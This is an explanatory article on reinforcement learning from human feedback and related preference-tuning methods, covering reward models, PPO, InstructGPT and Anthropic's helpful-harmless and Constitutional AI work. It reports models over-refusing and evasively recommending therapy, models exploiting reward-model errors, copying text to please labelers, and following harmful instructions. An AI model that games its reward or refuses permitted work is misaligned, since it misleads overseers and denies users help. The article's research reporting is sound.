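# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and other ways of tuning language models to preferences

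## How a language model learns from preferences

Preference tuning trains a language model on judgments of which answer is better, instead of on answers to copy. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to give answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind applied RLHF to simulated robots and Atari games in 2017, and a team at OpenAI applied it to a language model in 2019. OpenAI later used it to build ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022, and Anthropic, Meta, NVIDIA and others have since used RLHF or a similar method. Most newer methods change part of the short piece of mathematics behind RLHF.

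### From base model to assistant

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and choosing one and repeating the step produces a passage. Developers first train the model only to predict the next token, using trillions of tokens from the web, books and code. The result, called a base model, has absorbed a great deal of knowledge, but nothing in its training marks a question as something to answer. Because a list of questions is plausible text, a base model might continue "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026).

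Lambert also gives a real example, in which two models received the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, named George W. Bush but then went off topic, with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and a calendar entry for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

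Post-training is everything developers do to turn a base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with good answers and continue training with the same next-token objective as before. The data now consists of conversations, with special markers separating the user's words from the assistant's. Only the answer's tokens count toward the objective, so the model learns to write answers rather than predict what users will ask. OpenAI's early recipe used roughly 10,000 such examples; Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them written by other models. The gap between base models and assistants has narrowed a little because, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 1*, better data mixtures late in training are making base models more flexible.

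Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers, so someone has to write a good answer first. The training then raises the probability of that answer, token by token, but has no way to mark another answer as bad or as nearly as good.

### Why developers collect comparisons

Some goals are easy to recognize but hard to demonstrate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted a simulated robot to do a backflip. They did not know how to write a formula that would reward one, and people cannot easily demonstrate movements for a body so unlike their own. But a person can watch two clips, each a second or two long, and say which looks more like a backflip. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach the robot. The same is true of writing. Lambert points out that most people can say which of two poems is better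 without being able to write a masterpiece, and can recognize a helpful answer without being able to define "helpful" as a formula.

Instead of comparing answers, people could score each one out of ten. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) brought the method to language models at OpenAI in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. In early trials, they found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and their tests on synthetic tasks showed that comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Christiano and colleagues also found comparisons easier for people in some domains and no less informative.

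The basic unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label marking the better answer as "chosen" and the other as "rejected". In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. The chosen answer explains that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, while the rejected answer refers vaguely to light, the atmosphere and physics. "Chosen" only means better than the alternative, so the label is informative even when both answers are right or both are wrong. Some projects also ask how strong the preference is, on a scale of up to eight points, but they commonly reduce this to a simple choice before training. Much of today's preference data is AI feedback, meaning that a language model made the choice.

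Comparisons can be unreliable even when they are easier to make. Ziegler and colleagues had people pick the best of four short texts, where random guessing would produce agreement 25% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another in about 60% of cases, and with their hired labelers in only 38% to 46%, depending on the task. A model trained on such data has to learn from many conflicting judgments.

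### From comparisons to scores

Training needs a number for each answer, and the data holds only choices. The bridge is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden strength, and that the chance of a judge preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is answer 1's share of their combined strength. If we write each strength as the exponential of a score r, the formula becomes

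P(judge prefers answer 1) = sigmoid(r1 − r2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r1 − r2)))

The sigmoid function converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the two answers score 2 and 1. The gap is 1, and sigmoid(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts that a judge will prefer the first answer 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, in which the gap between two ratings predicts who will win.

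A reward model is a language model that produces such scores. Developers usually start from the model they have just fine-tuned and add a small layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt and answer into a single number. To train it, they score both answers in a preference pair, use the formula to compute the probability of the judge's choice, and adjust the parameters to raise that probability. They do this by minimizing the loss −log sigmoid(r chosen − r rejected), averaged over all pairs. If the first answer scores 2 and the second scores 1, this loss is 0.31 when the judge preferred the first and 1.31 when the judge preferred the second. The surprising label also changes the parameters more, so pairs whose labels the reward model already predicts with confidence have little effect on its training.

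The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so a score of 2 has no meaning on its own, and adding 10 to every score would leave every prediction unchanged. Adding 10 to the scores for just one prompt would also change no predictions, because each pair compares answers to the same prompt. The comparisons therefore don't directly show whether a poem that scores 2 is better than an answer to a tax question that scores 1.

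The Bradley-Terry formula is a convenient approximation of how people choose. It implies that a judge will almost never pick the worse answer when the two answers' scores are very far apart, whereas real people make mistakes at some constant rate. Christiano and colleagues accounted for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person responded at random. A deeper problem is that the formula uses one scale for all judges. If half the judges like brief answers and half like thorough ones, the reward model learns a compromise and cannot distinguish a difference in taste from an error.

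A language model also learns what judges reward, which may not be what the developers wanted. Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarize articles, but the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. The labelers preferred these copies even to summaries written by people. The researchers suspected that some labelers were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy.

### Training against the score

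Once there is a reward model, the language model can train to score well with it. In this setting researchers call the language model the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that chooses actions; here the action is a piece of text. Simply maximizing the score would be a mistake, because the reward model is only accurate for answers resembling those the judges saw. So developers keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and charge the policy for moving away from it:

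maximize: expected reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the reference model's, averaged over answers the policy produces. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. The number β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty, and lowering it lets the policy move further from the reference model to gain more reward. Ziegler and colleagues also use the penalty to keep some variety in the output and to preserve qualities the judges weren't asked about. In some of their tasks, labelers assessed only style, and the penalty was meant to keep the text coherent and on topic.

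This objective has an exact solution. The best possible policy takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by exp(reward/β), and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

best policy(answer) = reference(answer) × exp(reward/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of the multiplied probabilities over all possible answers.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, the reference model gives each a probability of 50%, and their rewards are 1 and 0. At β = 0.5, the better answer's probability is multiplied by exp(2), about 7.4, and the worse one's by 1. After rescaling so that the two probabilities sum to 1, the better answer's is 88%. At β = 2, the multiplier is only exp(0.5), about 1.65, and the better answer's probability is 62%.

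At β = 0.5, the best policy still gives the worse answer 12% of the time, because reducing that share further would increase the KL penalty by more than the reward. A policy that always gave the better answer would get a reward of 1, but its KL divergence would be 0.69, so the penalty would be 0.35 and the net score 0.65. The 88% policy gets a reward of 0.88 and a penalty of 0.16, for a net score of 0.72. The result also depends heavily on the reference model. If the reference model had given the better answer only a 1% chance, the same reward at β = 0.5 would have raised it to about 7%. An answer that the reference model could never produce would still have a probability of zero.

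The proof starts by combining the objective's two terms, both averages over the policy's own answers, into the average of reward − β log(policy/reference). Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimizing the average of log(policy/reference) − reward/β. Moving the reward inside the logarithm, and adding and subtracting log Z, makes that average equal to KL(policy, best policy) − log Z. Z doesn't depend on the policy, so minimizing the average means minimizing the KL divergence. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions match, so the minimum occurs only when the policy equals the formula above.

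Developers can't use the formula directly because Z sums over every text the model might write, so they approximate the solution by training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) rearranges the formula so that it doesn't need a separate reward model. Two other methods keep the reward model and work from samples.

The reinforcement learning approach uses a policy gradient. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update makes above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely. If four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the average is 0.425, so the first and third become more likely, the first most of all, and the other two become less likely. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert calls an answer's difference from the average score the "advantage". Most of the competing algorithms, including PPO, which OpenAI used, differ in how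 they estimate the advantage and how they limit the size of each update.

All four scores here are positive, so without subtracting the average, the update would push up the probability of every sampled answer. The model's direction of change would then depend heavily on which answers happened to be sampled. Subtracting a suitable baseline reduces this noise without changing the expected update. Comparing answers to the same prompt also cancels any arbitrary offset in the reward model's scores for that prompt. The KL penalty lowers an answer's score when the policy has become much more likely than the reference model to write it. The policy then writes new answers and the cycle repeats, often for thousands of batches.

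In rejection sampling, a cruder method, developers sample many answers to each prompt (10 to 30 or more in successful uses, according to Lambert), keep the ones the reward model scores highest, and run ordinary supervised fine-tuning on them. Of the four answers above, they would keep only the one that scored 0.7. They would discard the one that scored 0.2, so the model wouldn't learn to make that answer less likely, as it does with the policy gradient.

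In rejection sampling, some teams keep the best answer to each prompt, and others keep the best answers across all prompts. The second choice drops prompts on which every answer scored low, and it relies on comparisons between prompts, which preference pairs do not directly support. Lambert calls rejection sampling one of the most widely used and least documented methods in the field, and says that no one has explained why it works so well. A related method, best-of-N sampling, picks the top answer when a user asks a question and does not change the model's parameters.

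### Whose answers the model trains on

In both methods the model trains on answers that it wrote itself, which are called on-policy data. Off-policy data comes from people, other models, or a much older version of the same model. In reinforcement learning, "on-policy" strictly means that the latest version of the policy wrote the answers used for each update. With preference pairs, people use the term more loosely for answers from the model being trained or a closely related one.

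A reward model's scores become less trustworthy as the policy changes, because the policy starts to write answers unlike those the judges compared. This is one reason to prefer on-policy data. Ziegler and colleagues tested whether it helps by training some policies with comparisons of only the original model's answers, and others with fresh comparisons collected during training. For summaries in one of their two datasets, labelers preferred the policy with fresh comparisons 71% of the time. Fresh comparisons made no difference on the simpler style tasks, perhaps because those tasks needed so little data. So the benefit probably depends on how much the policy has to change.

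On-policy training also seems to damage a model's existing abilities less. Lambert reports experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) in which the loss of old skills closely tracked the KL divergence from the starting model (R² = 0.96). Models drifted less under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning. The researchers found that the whole difference came from training on the model's own answers, rather than from reinforcement learning's ability to make bad answers less likely. A model's own answers are already somewhat likely, so reinforcing the good ones changes it only a little, whereas training on text from elsewhere can change it a lot.

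But off-policy data is much more convenient, because a team can download a file of preference pairs and reuse it without generating and judging new answers during training. The original form of DPO uses such a fixed file, and many developers accept some loss of quality for the simplicity.

### Three kinds of post-training in use today

Current assistants and agents usually go through three kinds of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the format of a conversation and an initial set of skills. Preference tuning works on whole answers and mainly improves tone, style and other qualities that are hard to define, with a smaller gain in capability. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) suits problems with checkable answers. A program compares the answer to a math problem with the known solution, or runs the code the model wrote, and the result replaces the reward model's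 score. The policy gradient works just as well with this result because it only requires a number for each answer.

Tülu 3, from late 2024, used all three in that order, with about a million examples, a million preference pairs and 10,000 checkable prompts. Since then, according to Lambert, reinforcement learning has taken a growing share of the computing power used to train leading models. Some developers now add on-policy distillation, in which the model writes answers and learns to match the probabilities that a stronger or more specialized model gives each token. Xiaomi and NVIDIA, for example, train separate specialist models and then use this technique to merge their skills into one model.

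## OpenAI's InstructGPT and the three-step method

InstructGPT is a family of models that OpenAI made from GPT-3, its 2020 base model, and described in early 2022. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers, trained a reward model on people's rankings of answers, and then used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model to produce answers that the reward model scored higher. Its researchers had already tried most of these methods on robots, games and summaries. With InstructGPT they applied them to whatever requests customers typed. Ten months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with nearly the same procedure.

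### From robots to summaries

The 2017 experiments tested whether comparisons could replace a known score. Christiano and colleagues nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true score on eight simulated robotics tasks, using 700 comparisons from a person. Atari games were harder, and with 5,500 comparisons the agents learned a good deal on most of the seven games but matched ordinary reinforcement learning on only some. The researchers also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In an early case of over-optimization, the Pong agent then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played the same volley over and over.

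Two years later Ziegler and colleagues moved the method to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, which roughly indicate its size). After only 5,000 comparisons, labelers preferred the tuned model's "vividly descriptive" story continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. The researchers partly blamed the copying in their models' summaries on how they had collected labels. They had done so while the model trained, so the reward model might already have learned from a careless labeler's choices by the time they noticed. They recommended collecting labels in batches instead.

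Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, took this advice. They sent comparisons out in large batches, gave labelers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and answered questions in a shared chat room. Labelers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. The models had to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, and people compared the results with summaries written by the posts' own authors. People preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback 61% of the time. They preferred those from a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the authors' summaries, 43% of the time. The feedback models wrote longer summaries, and length explained about a third of the gap between feedback and imitation for the 6.7-billion-parameter models.

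### The labelers and the prompts

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings. Nineteen of the contractors later answered a survey about themselves. Most were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each), followed by American (17%).

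The instructions asked for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, for example, a truthful answer rejects the premise rather than calling the matter unclear. These aims can conflict. The researchers had the contractors put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because that was what the researchers really cared about.

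Most prompts came from customers who had tried an earlier InstructGPT model on OpenAI's Playground, a web page for experimenting with its models. They saw a recurring notice that OpenAI might train on what they typed. The researchers took at most 200 prompts from any one user and made sure that no customer's prompts appeared in both the training and test sets. Of the prompts, 46% asked for a piece of writing, such as a story or an advertisement, and at least 96% of the data was in English. Few people sent plain instructions to GPT-3, so the labelers had to write prompts to train the first InstructGPT model.

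### From rankings to a reward model

Each step had its own training set:

| Step | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from customers | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

A labeler who ranks several answers produces many preference pairs. Four answers give six pairs and nine give 36, so the 33,207 prompts for the reward model yielded between roughly 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before the researchers dropped ties. Ranking also saves time, because the labeler reads the prompt once for all of its comparisons.

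However, pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, an answer from a nine-way ranking could appear in eight separate updates, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. They solved this by putting every pair from one prompt into the same update, which also took less computing power because the reward model scored each answer only once.

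The labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The researchers split the labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested how well each model predicted people's choices. Accuracy was 72.4% for labelers whose data the model had trained on and 69.6% for the group left out. Both figures are close to the rate at which labelers agreed with one another, so much of the models' error was probably disagreement between people.

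The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when the policy had 175 billion. Larger reward models were less stable to train and would have made reinforcement learning require much more computation. Because the scores have no natural zero, the researchers shifted them so that the labelers' own example answers averaged 0.

### How PPO changes the model

The reinforcement learning step used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method designed to avoid changing the policy too much at once. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues had developed it at OpenAI for simulated robots and Atari games (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017).

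In InstructGPT's version, the policy answers a random customer prompt, and the reward model scores the whole answer once it is finished. The KL penalty applies at every token. The reference model is the supervised model, and β is 0.02. If the policy gave a token a probability of 30% and the reference model gave it 10%, the penalty for that token is 0.02 × log(30/10), or about 0.02. The sum of these penalties over an answer is the usual KL penalty. Labelers rated the results poorly both with no penalty and with β at 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

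A score that arrives only at the end leaves open which tokens earned it. PPO handles this with a value model, here another 6-billion-parameter language model that starts as a copy of the reward model. It reads the prompt and the answer so far and predicts how much reward is still to come. Suppose it predicts 0.50 before a token and 0.80 after it, and the token's KL penalty is 0.02. Then the token improved the outlook by 0.28:

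−0.02 + 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.28

This is the simplest estimate of the token's advantage. PPO usually also adds the corresponding figures for later tokens, often with less weight for more distant ones, since the value model's predictions may be wrong. With a good value model, each token gets its own baseline, so the method doesn't need several answers to the same prompt to calculate an average.

The safeguard in PPO concerns data that goes slightly stale. For InstructGPT, the policy wrote 512 answers at a time, and the researchers split them into eight groups of 64 and updated the policy once per group. At the first update, the policy is exactly the model that wrote the answers. By the eighth it has already changed seven times. PPO therefore tracks the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when the policy wrote the answer, and maximizes

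min(ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 0.8, 1.2) × advantage)

where "clip" replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. Take a token that had a probability of 0.20 when the policy wrote it:

| Advantage | Probability now | Ratio | Ratio × advantage | Clipped ratio × advantage | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| +0.5 | 0.24 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
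| +0.5 | 0.30 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| −0.5 | 0.10 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| −0.5 | 0.30 | 1.5 | −0.75 | −0.60 | −0.75 |

With a positive advantage, raising the probability from 0.20 to 0.24 improves the objective from 0.50 to 0.60. Raising it further to 0.30 gains nothing, so the token no longer contributes to the update. With a negative advantage, lowering the probability helps only until 0.16, where the ratio is 0.8, so 0.10 scores no better. The last row shows why the formula takes the smaller value. The token was a bad choice, yet its probability has risen to 0.30, perhaps as a side effect of updates for other tokens. With clipping alone, the token would contribute nothing to correcting this. The minimum keeps the full −0.75, so the next update still pushes the probability back down.

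The clip removes the incentive to change a token's probability further, but the probability can still change because all tokens share the same parameters and an update for one token affects others. The clip measures change from the policy a few updates earlier, so many small permitted steps could still have added up to a large change over InstructGPT's run of about 500 batches. The KL penalty measures change from the supervised model throughout training.

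Schulman and colleagues had good evidence for clipping, though it came from seven simulated robotics tasks rather than language. Scores were scaled so that random behavior got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74. With neither, the average was −0.39, largely because the score on one task was far worse than random after training.

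### What the labelers preferred

The main test used prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. Labelers compared each model's answers with those of a common baseline, the 175-billion-parameter supervised model. By this measure, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When labelers compared the 175-billion-parameter versions directly, they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time.

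GPT-3 could follow instructions better with a good prompt. Two of the researchers competed to find the best opening text, spending an hour each, but GPT-3 with the winning text still lost to InstructGPT 71% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning did better than prompting, and the full method did better still, beating the supervised model of the same size in about 73% of comparisons. Since both of those models had learned from example answers, the 73% figure is the best measure of what the rankings and reinforcement learning added.

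This test could have favored InstructGPT in two ways. First, customers had written the prompts for an InstructGPT model, so the researchers repeated the test with prompts sent to GPT-3 and got similar results. Second, the judges were the same people whose preferences the models had been trained on. Another group of labelers, who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. However, they came from the same vendors, so their choices are weak evidence of what the wider public would prefer.

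In tests, InstructGPT was more truthful than GPT-3, but the size of the gain depended on the prompt. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions designed to elicit popular myths, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. When the prompt included a few sample questions and answers, the largest GPT-3 gave a true and informative answer 25% of the time and the largest InstructGPT 69%. When the prompt also told the models to say "I have no comment" unless they were certain, the figures were 24% and 32%, partly because InstructGPT often declined to answer. On customers' tasks that should use only the information supplied, such as summarizing a text, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

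Toxicity showed more clearly what the training had changed. The researchers gave the models the beginnings of sentences to complete and had an automatic classifier rate the results from 0 to 1. These are the averages for the largest models:

| Instruction | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Be polite and respectful | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.29 | 0.40 |

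InstructGPT had become better at doing as it was told, for good or ill. Two tests of social bias showed no improvement over GPT-3.

InstructGPT also made mistakes that seem to come from its training data. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it generated several theories. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it responded that no one could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that few of the training prompts contained false premises, and that labelers had rewarded hedging because their instructions told them to value humility about what one knows.

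All this took far less compute than pretraining. Reinforcement learning for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days (one is a quadrillion operations per second for a day) and supervised fine-tuning took 4.9, while pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI wrote that the process "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that users struggled to bring out with prompts. It argued that the process could teach the model only a limited amount that was new, because it used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining. The comparison with a model 100 times larger therefore measures how well the answers suited customers, and does not show that the small model knew as much.

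### The alignment tax

The same training made the models worse at some tasks. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax", meaning a loss of ability that comes with making a model behave as people want. They worried that this loss would give people a reason to use more capable models that behave less well.

The losses appeared on standard academic tests. The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included a few worked examples:

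| Test | GPT-3 | After PPO | After PPO with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

OpenAI's explanation was that the models had trained only on customers' tasks, which rarely resembled these tests. The fix was to keep some of the original training going. For every answer the policy wrote during reinforcement learning, the researchers also gave it eight passages from GPT-3's pretraining data and trained it to predict the next token, as before. This added one term to the objective:

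maximize: expected reward − β × KL(policy, reference) + γ × log-probability of pretraining text

The weight γ (gamma) was 27.8. The resulting models regained most of the lost performance, and labelers liked them about as much as those trained without the mix. The researchers called this version InstructGPT.

The mixed version recovered only part of the lost performance on DROP. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the PPO model 13.1 and the mixed version 15.2. The supervised model scored 15.8, so most of the loss probably came before reinforcement learning began.

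A simpler remedy, strengthening the KL penalty to keep the policy closer to where it started, did not fully restore performance on SQuAD and DROP, and it sharply reduced the reward. The researchers tested this on the smallest model, measuring the distance from the original GPT-3 and raising β as high as 2, which is 100 times its usual value. The penalty probably fell short because it only measures change on the answers the policy writes to customers' prompts. It doesn't directly penalize forgetting how to translate French if hardly anyone in the training data asks for a translation, whereas pretraining text covers a much wider range of material.

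### Whose preferences these were

Ouyang and colleagues were careful not to claim they had aligned a model with human values in general. InstructGPT reflected the choices of about 40 mostly English-speaking contractors, who followed OpenAI's instructions and answered prompts from OpenAI's customers. For most of the project, those customers came from a waitlist, and the first people on it were OpenAI employees. To save money, the researchers had most comparisons labeled by only one contractor each, which made it hard to find the prompts on which people disagreed. They noted that even with more labels, the average preference may be the wrong target, for instance when a text mainly affects a minority group.

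The researchers also left refusals for later. Because training put helpfulness first, InstructGPT usually followed harmful instructions too. They thought training a model to refuse was important but difficult, because the same request can be harmful in one setting and useful in another, and a model might also learn to refuse innocent requests.

### ChatGPT and the spread of the recipe

OpenAI trained its products somewhat differently from the published method. When it made InstructGPT models the default for customers in January 2022, it said they used the same human feedback but a slightly different training method. A later model, text-davinci-002, seems to have been trained without reinforcement learning. According to a Scale AI post quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*, it learned by supervised fine-tuning on examples written by people and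 high-scoring answers generated by models, which is close to rejection sampling. Its successor, text-davinci-003, used RLHF and came out in the same week as ChatGPT.

OpenAI published a short description of ChatGPT's training, but no paper with dataset sizes or test results. *Introducing ChatGPT* describes the same methods as for InstructGPT, with changes to the data. People wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and could consult suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* reported that, for the reward model, OpenAI recorded trainers' conversations with the chatbot, randomly selected some of the chatbot's messages, generated alternatives and had trainers rate them. OpenAI then ran PPO and repeated the process several times. It started from a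 GPT-3.5 series model that had finished training in early 2022. The documented changes from InstructGPT were therefore the conversational data and a newer base model, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

After ChatGPT's success, other developers used the three steps as a template. Lambert recalls that many of them built their early efforts on PPO because they knew OpenAI had used a version of it. PPO is demanding to run because it keeps four language models in memory (the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model) and trains two of them at once. Several later algorithms drop the value model and go back to comparing an answer's score with the scores of other answers, which saves memory and is simpler to run. Researchers are still reworking other parts of PPO. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, starts from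 PPO's clipped objective and proposes a method without the clip.

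## Anthropic's Claude and feedback from AI models

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described its version of RLHF in April 2022, soon after OpenAI described InstructGPT. OpenAI had put off training its model to refuse requests, whereas Anthropic trained its models to be harmless as well as helpful and found that the two goals conflicted. In December 2022 it published Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model uses written principles to judge which answers are less harmful. AI feedback has since become a standard part of post-training, and Anthropic now also trains Claude to understand the principles.

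### Separate data for helpfulness and harm

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had contractors chat with 52-billion-parameter models that gave two answers at each turn. For the helpfulness data, contractors asked for help with any task involving text and picked the more helpful and honest answer. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behavior, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful answer. Each conversation continued from the answer they picked, so the helpfulness conversations tended to improve while the harmlessness ones tended to get worse.

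| Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best of several samples (usually 16), according to an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, replaced about once a week | 22,000 | 0 |

Anthropic's researchers mostly let the contractors decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They checked the quality of the contractors' writing rather than their labels, guessing that good writers would also be good judges. Contractors and researchers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, against 77% in OpenAI's summarization work. The contractors often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work.

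A reward model trained only on the helpfulness data did much worse than chance on the harmlessness data, and vice versa. This makes sense because the most helpful answer to a would-be bank robber, for example, is also the most harmful one. Training on a mixture let a reward model learn both, and larger models handled the mixture better. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times its normal weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a 13-million-parameter reward model but by only 1.5% for the 52-billion-parameter one.

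The conflict also showed up in the policies. Early versions recommended therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimized for harmlessness and under-optimized for helpfulness. Refusing is easy to learn, since the model only has to recognize a sensitive request. Because contractors had always picked the worse answer, the data also contained few examples of a very good response to a harmful request, such as one that tries to talk the person out of it. Using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning partly fixed the problem.

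### Weekly retraining and the square root of KL

Reward models are less reliable for very good answers, because the comparisons include few of them. To measure this, the researchers split their data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored it with both. The scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, because the policy had started to exploit that model's errors. The test would not detect errors that both reward models shared.

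To fix this, they let contractors talk to the best current policies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and policy. They repeated this roughly weekly for about five weeks. Reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied, so they deployed several versions at once. To test whether fresh data helped even when the amount of data stayed the same, they compared two policies whose reward models were each trained on about 44,000 comparisons. One set came entirely from the starting model, and the other was an even mix of the three sources in the table. Contractors clearly preferred the policy trained on the mix.

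The researchers also found a simple regularity. For much of training, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, so quadrupling the KL divergence doubled the gain in reward. Their explanation is that most of the training involved fairly small changes. If the policy moves a small distance d, reward changes in proportion to d, because the starting model was not already at a peak of reward. KL divergence starts at its minimum, zero, so it grows with d²:

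reward gain ≈ a × d, and KL ≈ b × d², so reward gain ≈ (a/√b) × √KL

The exact solution to the RLHF objective shows the same pattern. If two answers have rewards of 1 and 0 and each start with a probability of 50%, the best policy at β = 2 gains 0.12 in expected reward at a KL divergence of 0.03. At β = 0.5, it gains 0.38 at a KL divergence of 0.33. The KL divergence is about 11 times larger and the gain about 3 times larger, which is close to the square root of 11.

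Bai and colleagues thought the rule could help predict how far a policy must move to reach a given reward. More speculatively, they suggested that a policy still on the line might only be favoring behaviors it already had, without learning new skills.

On standard tests, RLHF improved the 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models when the prompt contained no worked examples, and made little difference when it did. Smaller models got worse. Anthropic did not mix in pretraining text, as OpenAI had done to limit its losses. OpenAI's largest model was bigger than Anthropic's, so size doesn't explain the difference in results. The choice of tests may explain part of it, because OpenAI's largest losses were in translation and questions about a passage, which Anthropic's seven tests didn't cover. Anthropic also skipped supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers. That fine-tuning probably caused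 most of InstructGPT's loss on DROP, a test of questions about a passage. Anthropic's gains were modest. RLHF improved a model's Python programming, but a good prompt improved the original model slightly more.

### Constitutional AI, step by step

The April models often refused controversial questions, and one objectionable request could make them evasive for the rest of the conversation. Contractors had rewarded this behavior. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted a model that would turn down harmful requests and explain why. They also wanted people to be able to read the aims of the training, and nobody can summarize what tens of thousands of labels teach a model. They therefore wrote a short list of principles about harm, 16 for each of the method's two phases, and called it a constitution.

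The first phase begins with a model trained with RLHF only to be helpful, so it will assist with almost anything. One prompt asks for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi.

1. The model recommends an app called VeryEasyHack, which doesn't exist.
2. The researchers add an instruction to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in that answer. The model writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
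3. They add an instruction to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The new answer advises against the hack and warns of legal trouble.
4. They remove the critique and attach the new answer directly to the original prompt.

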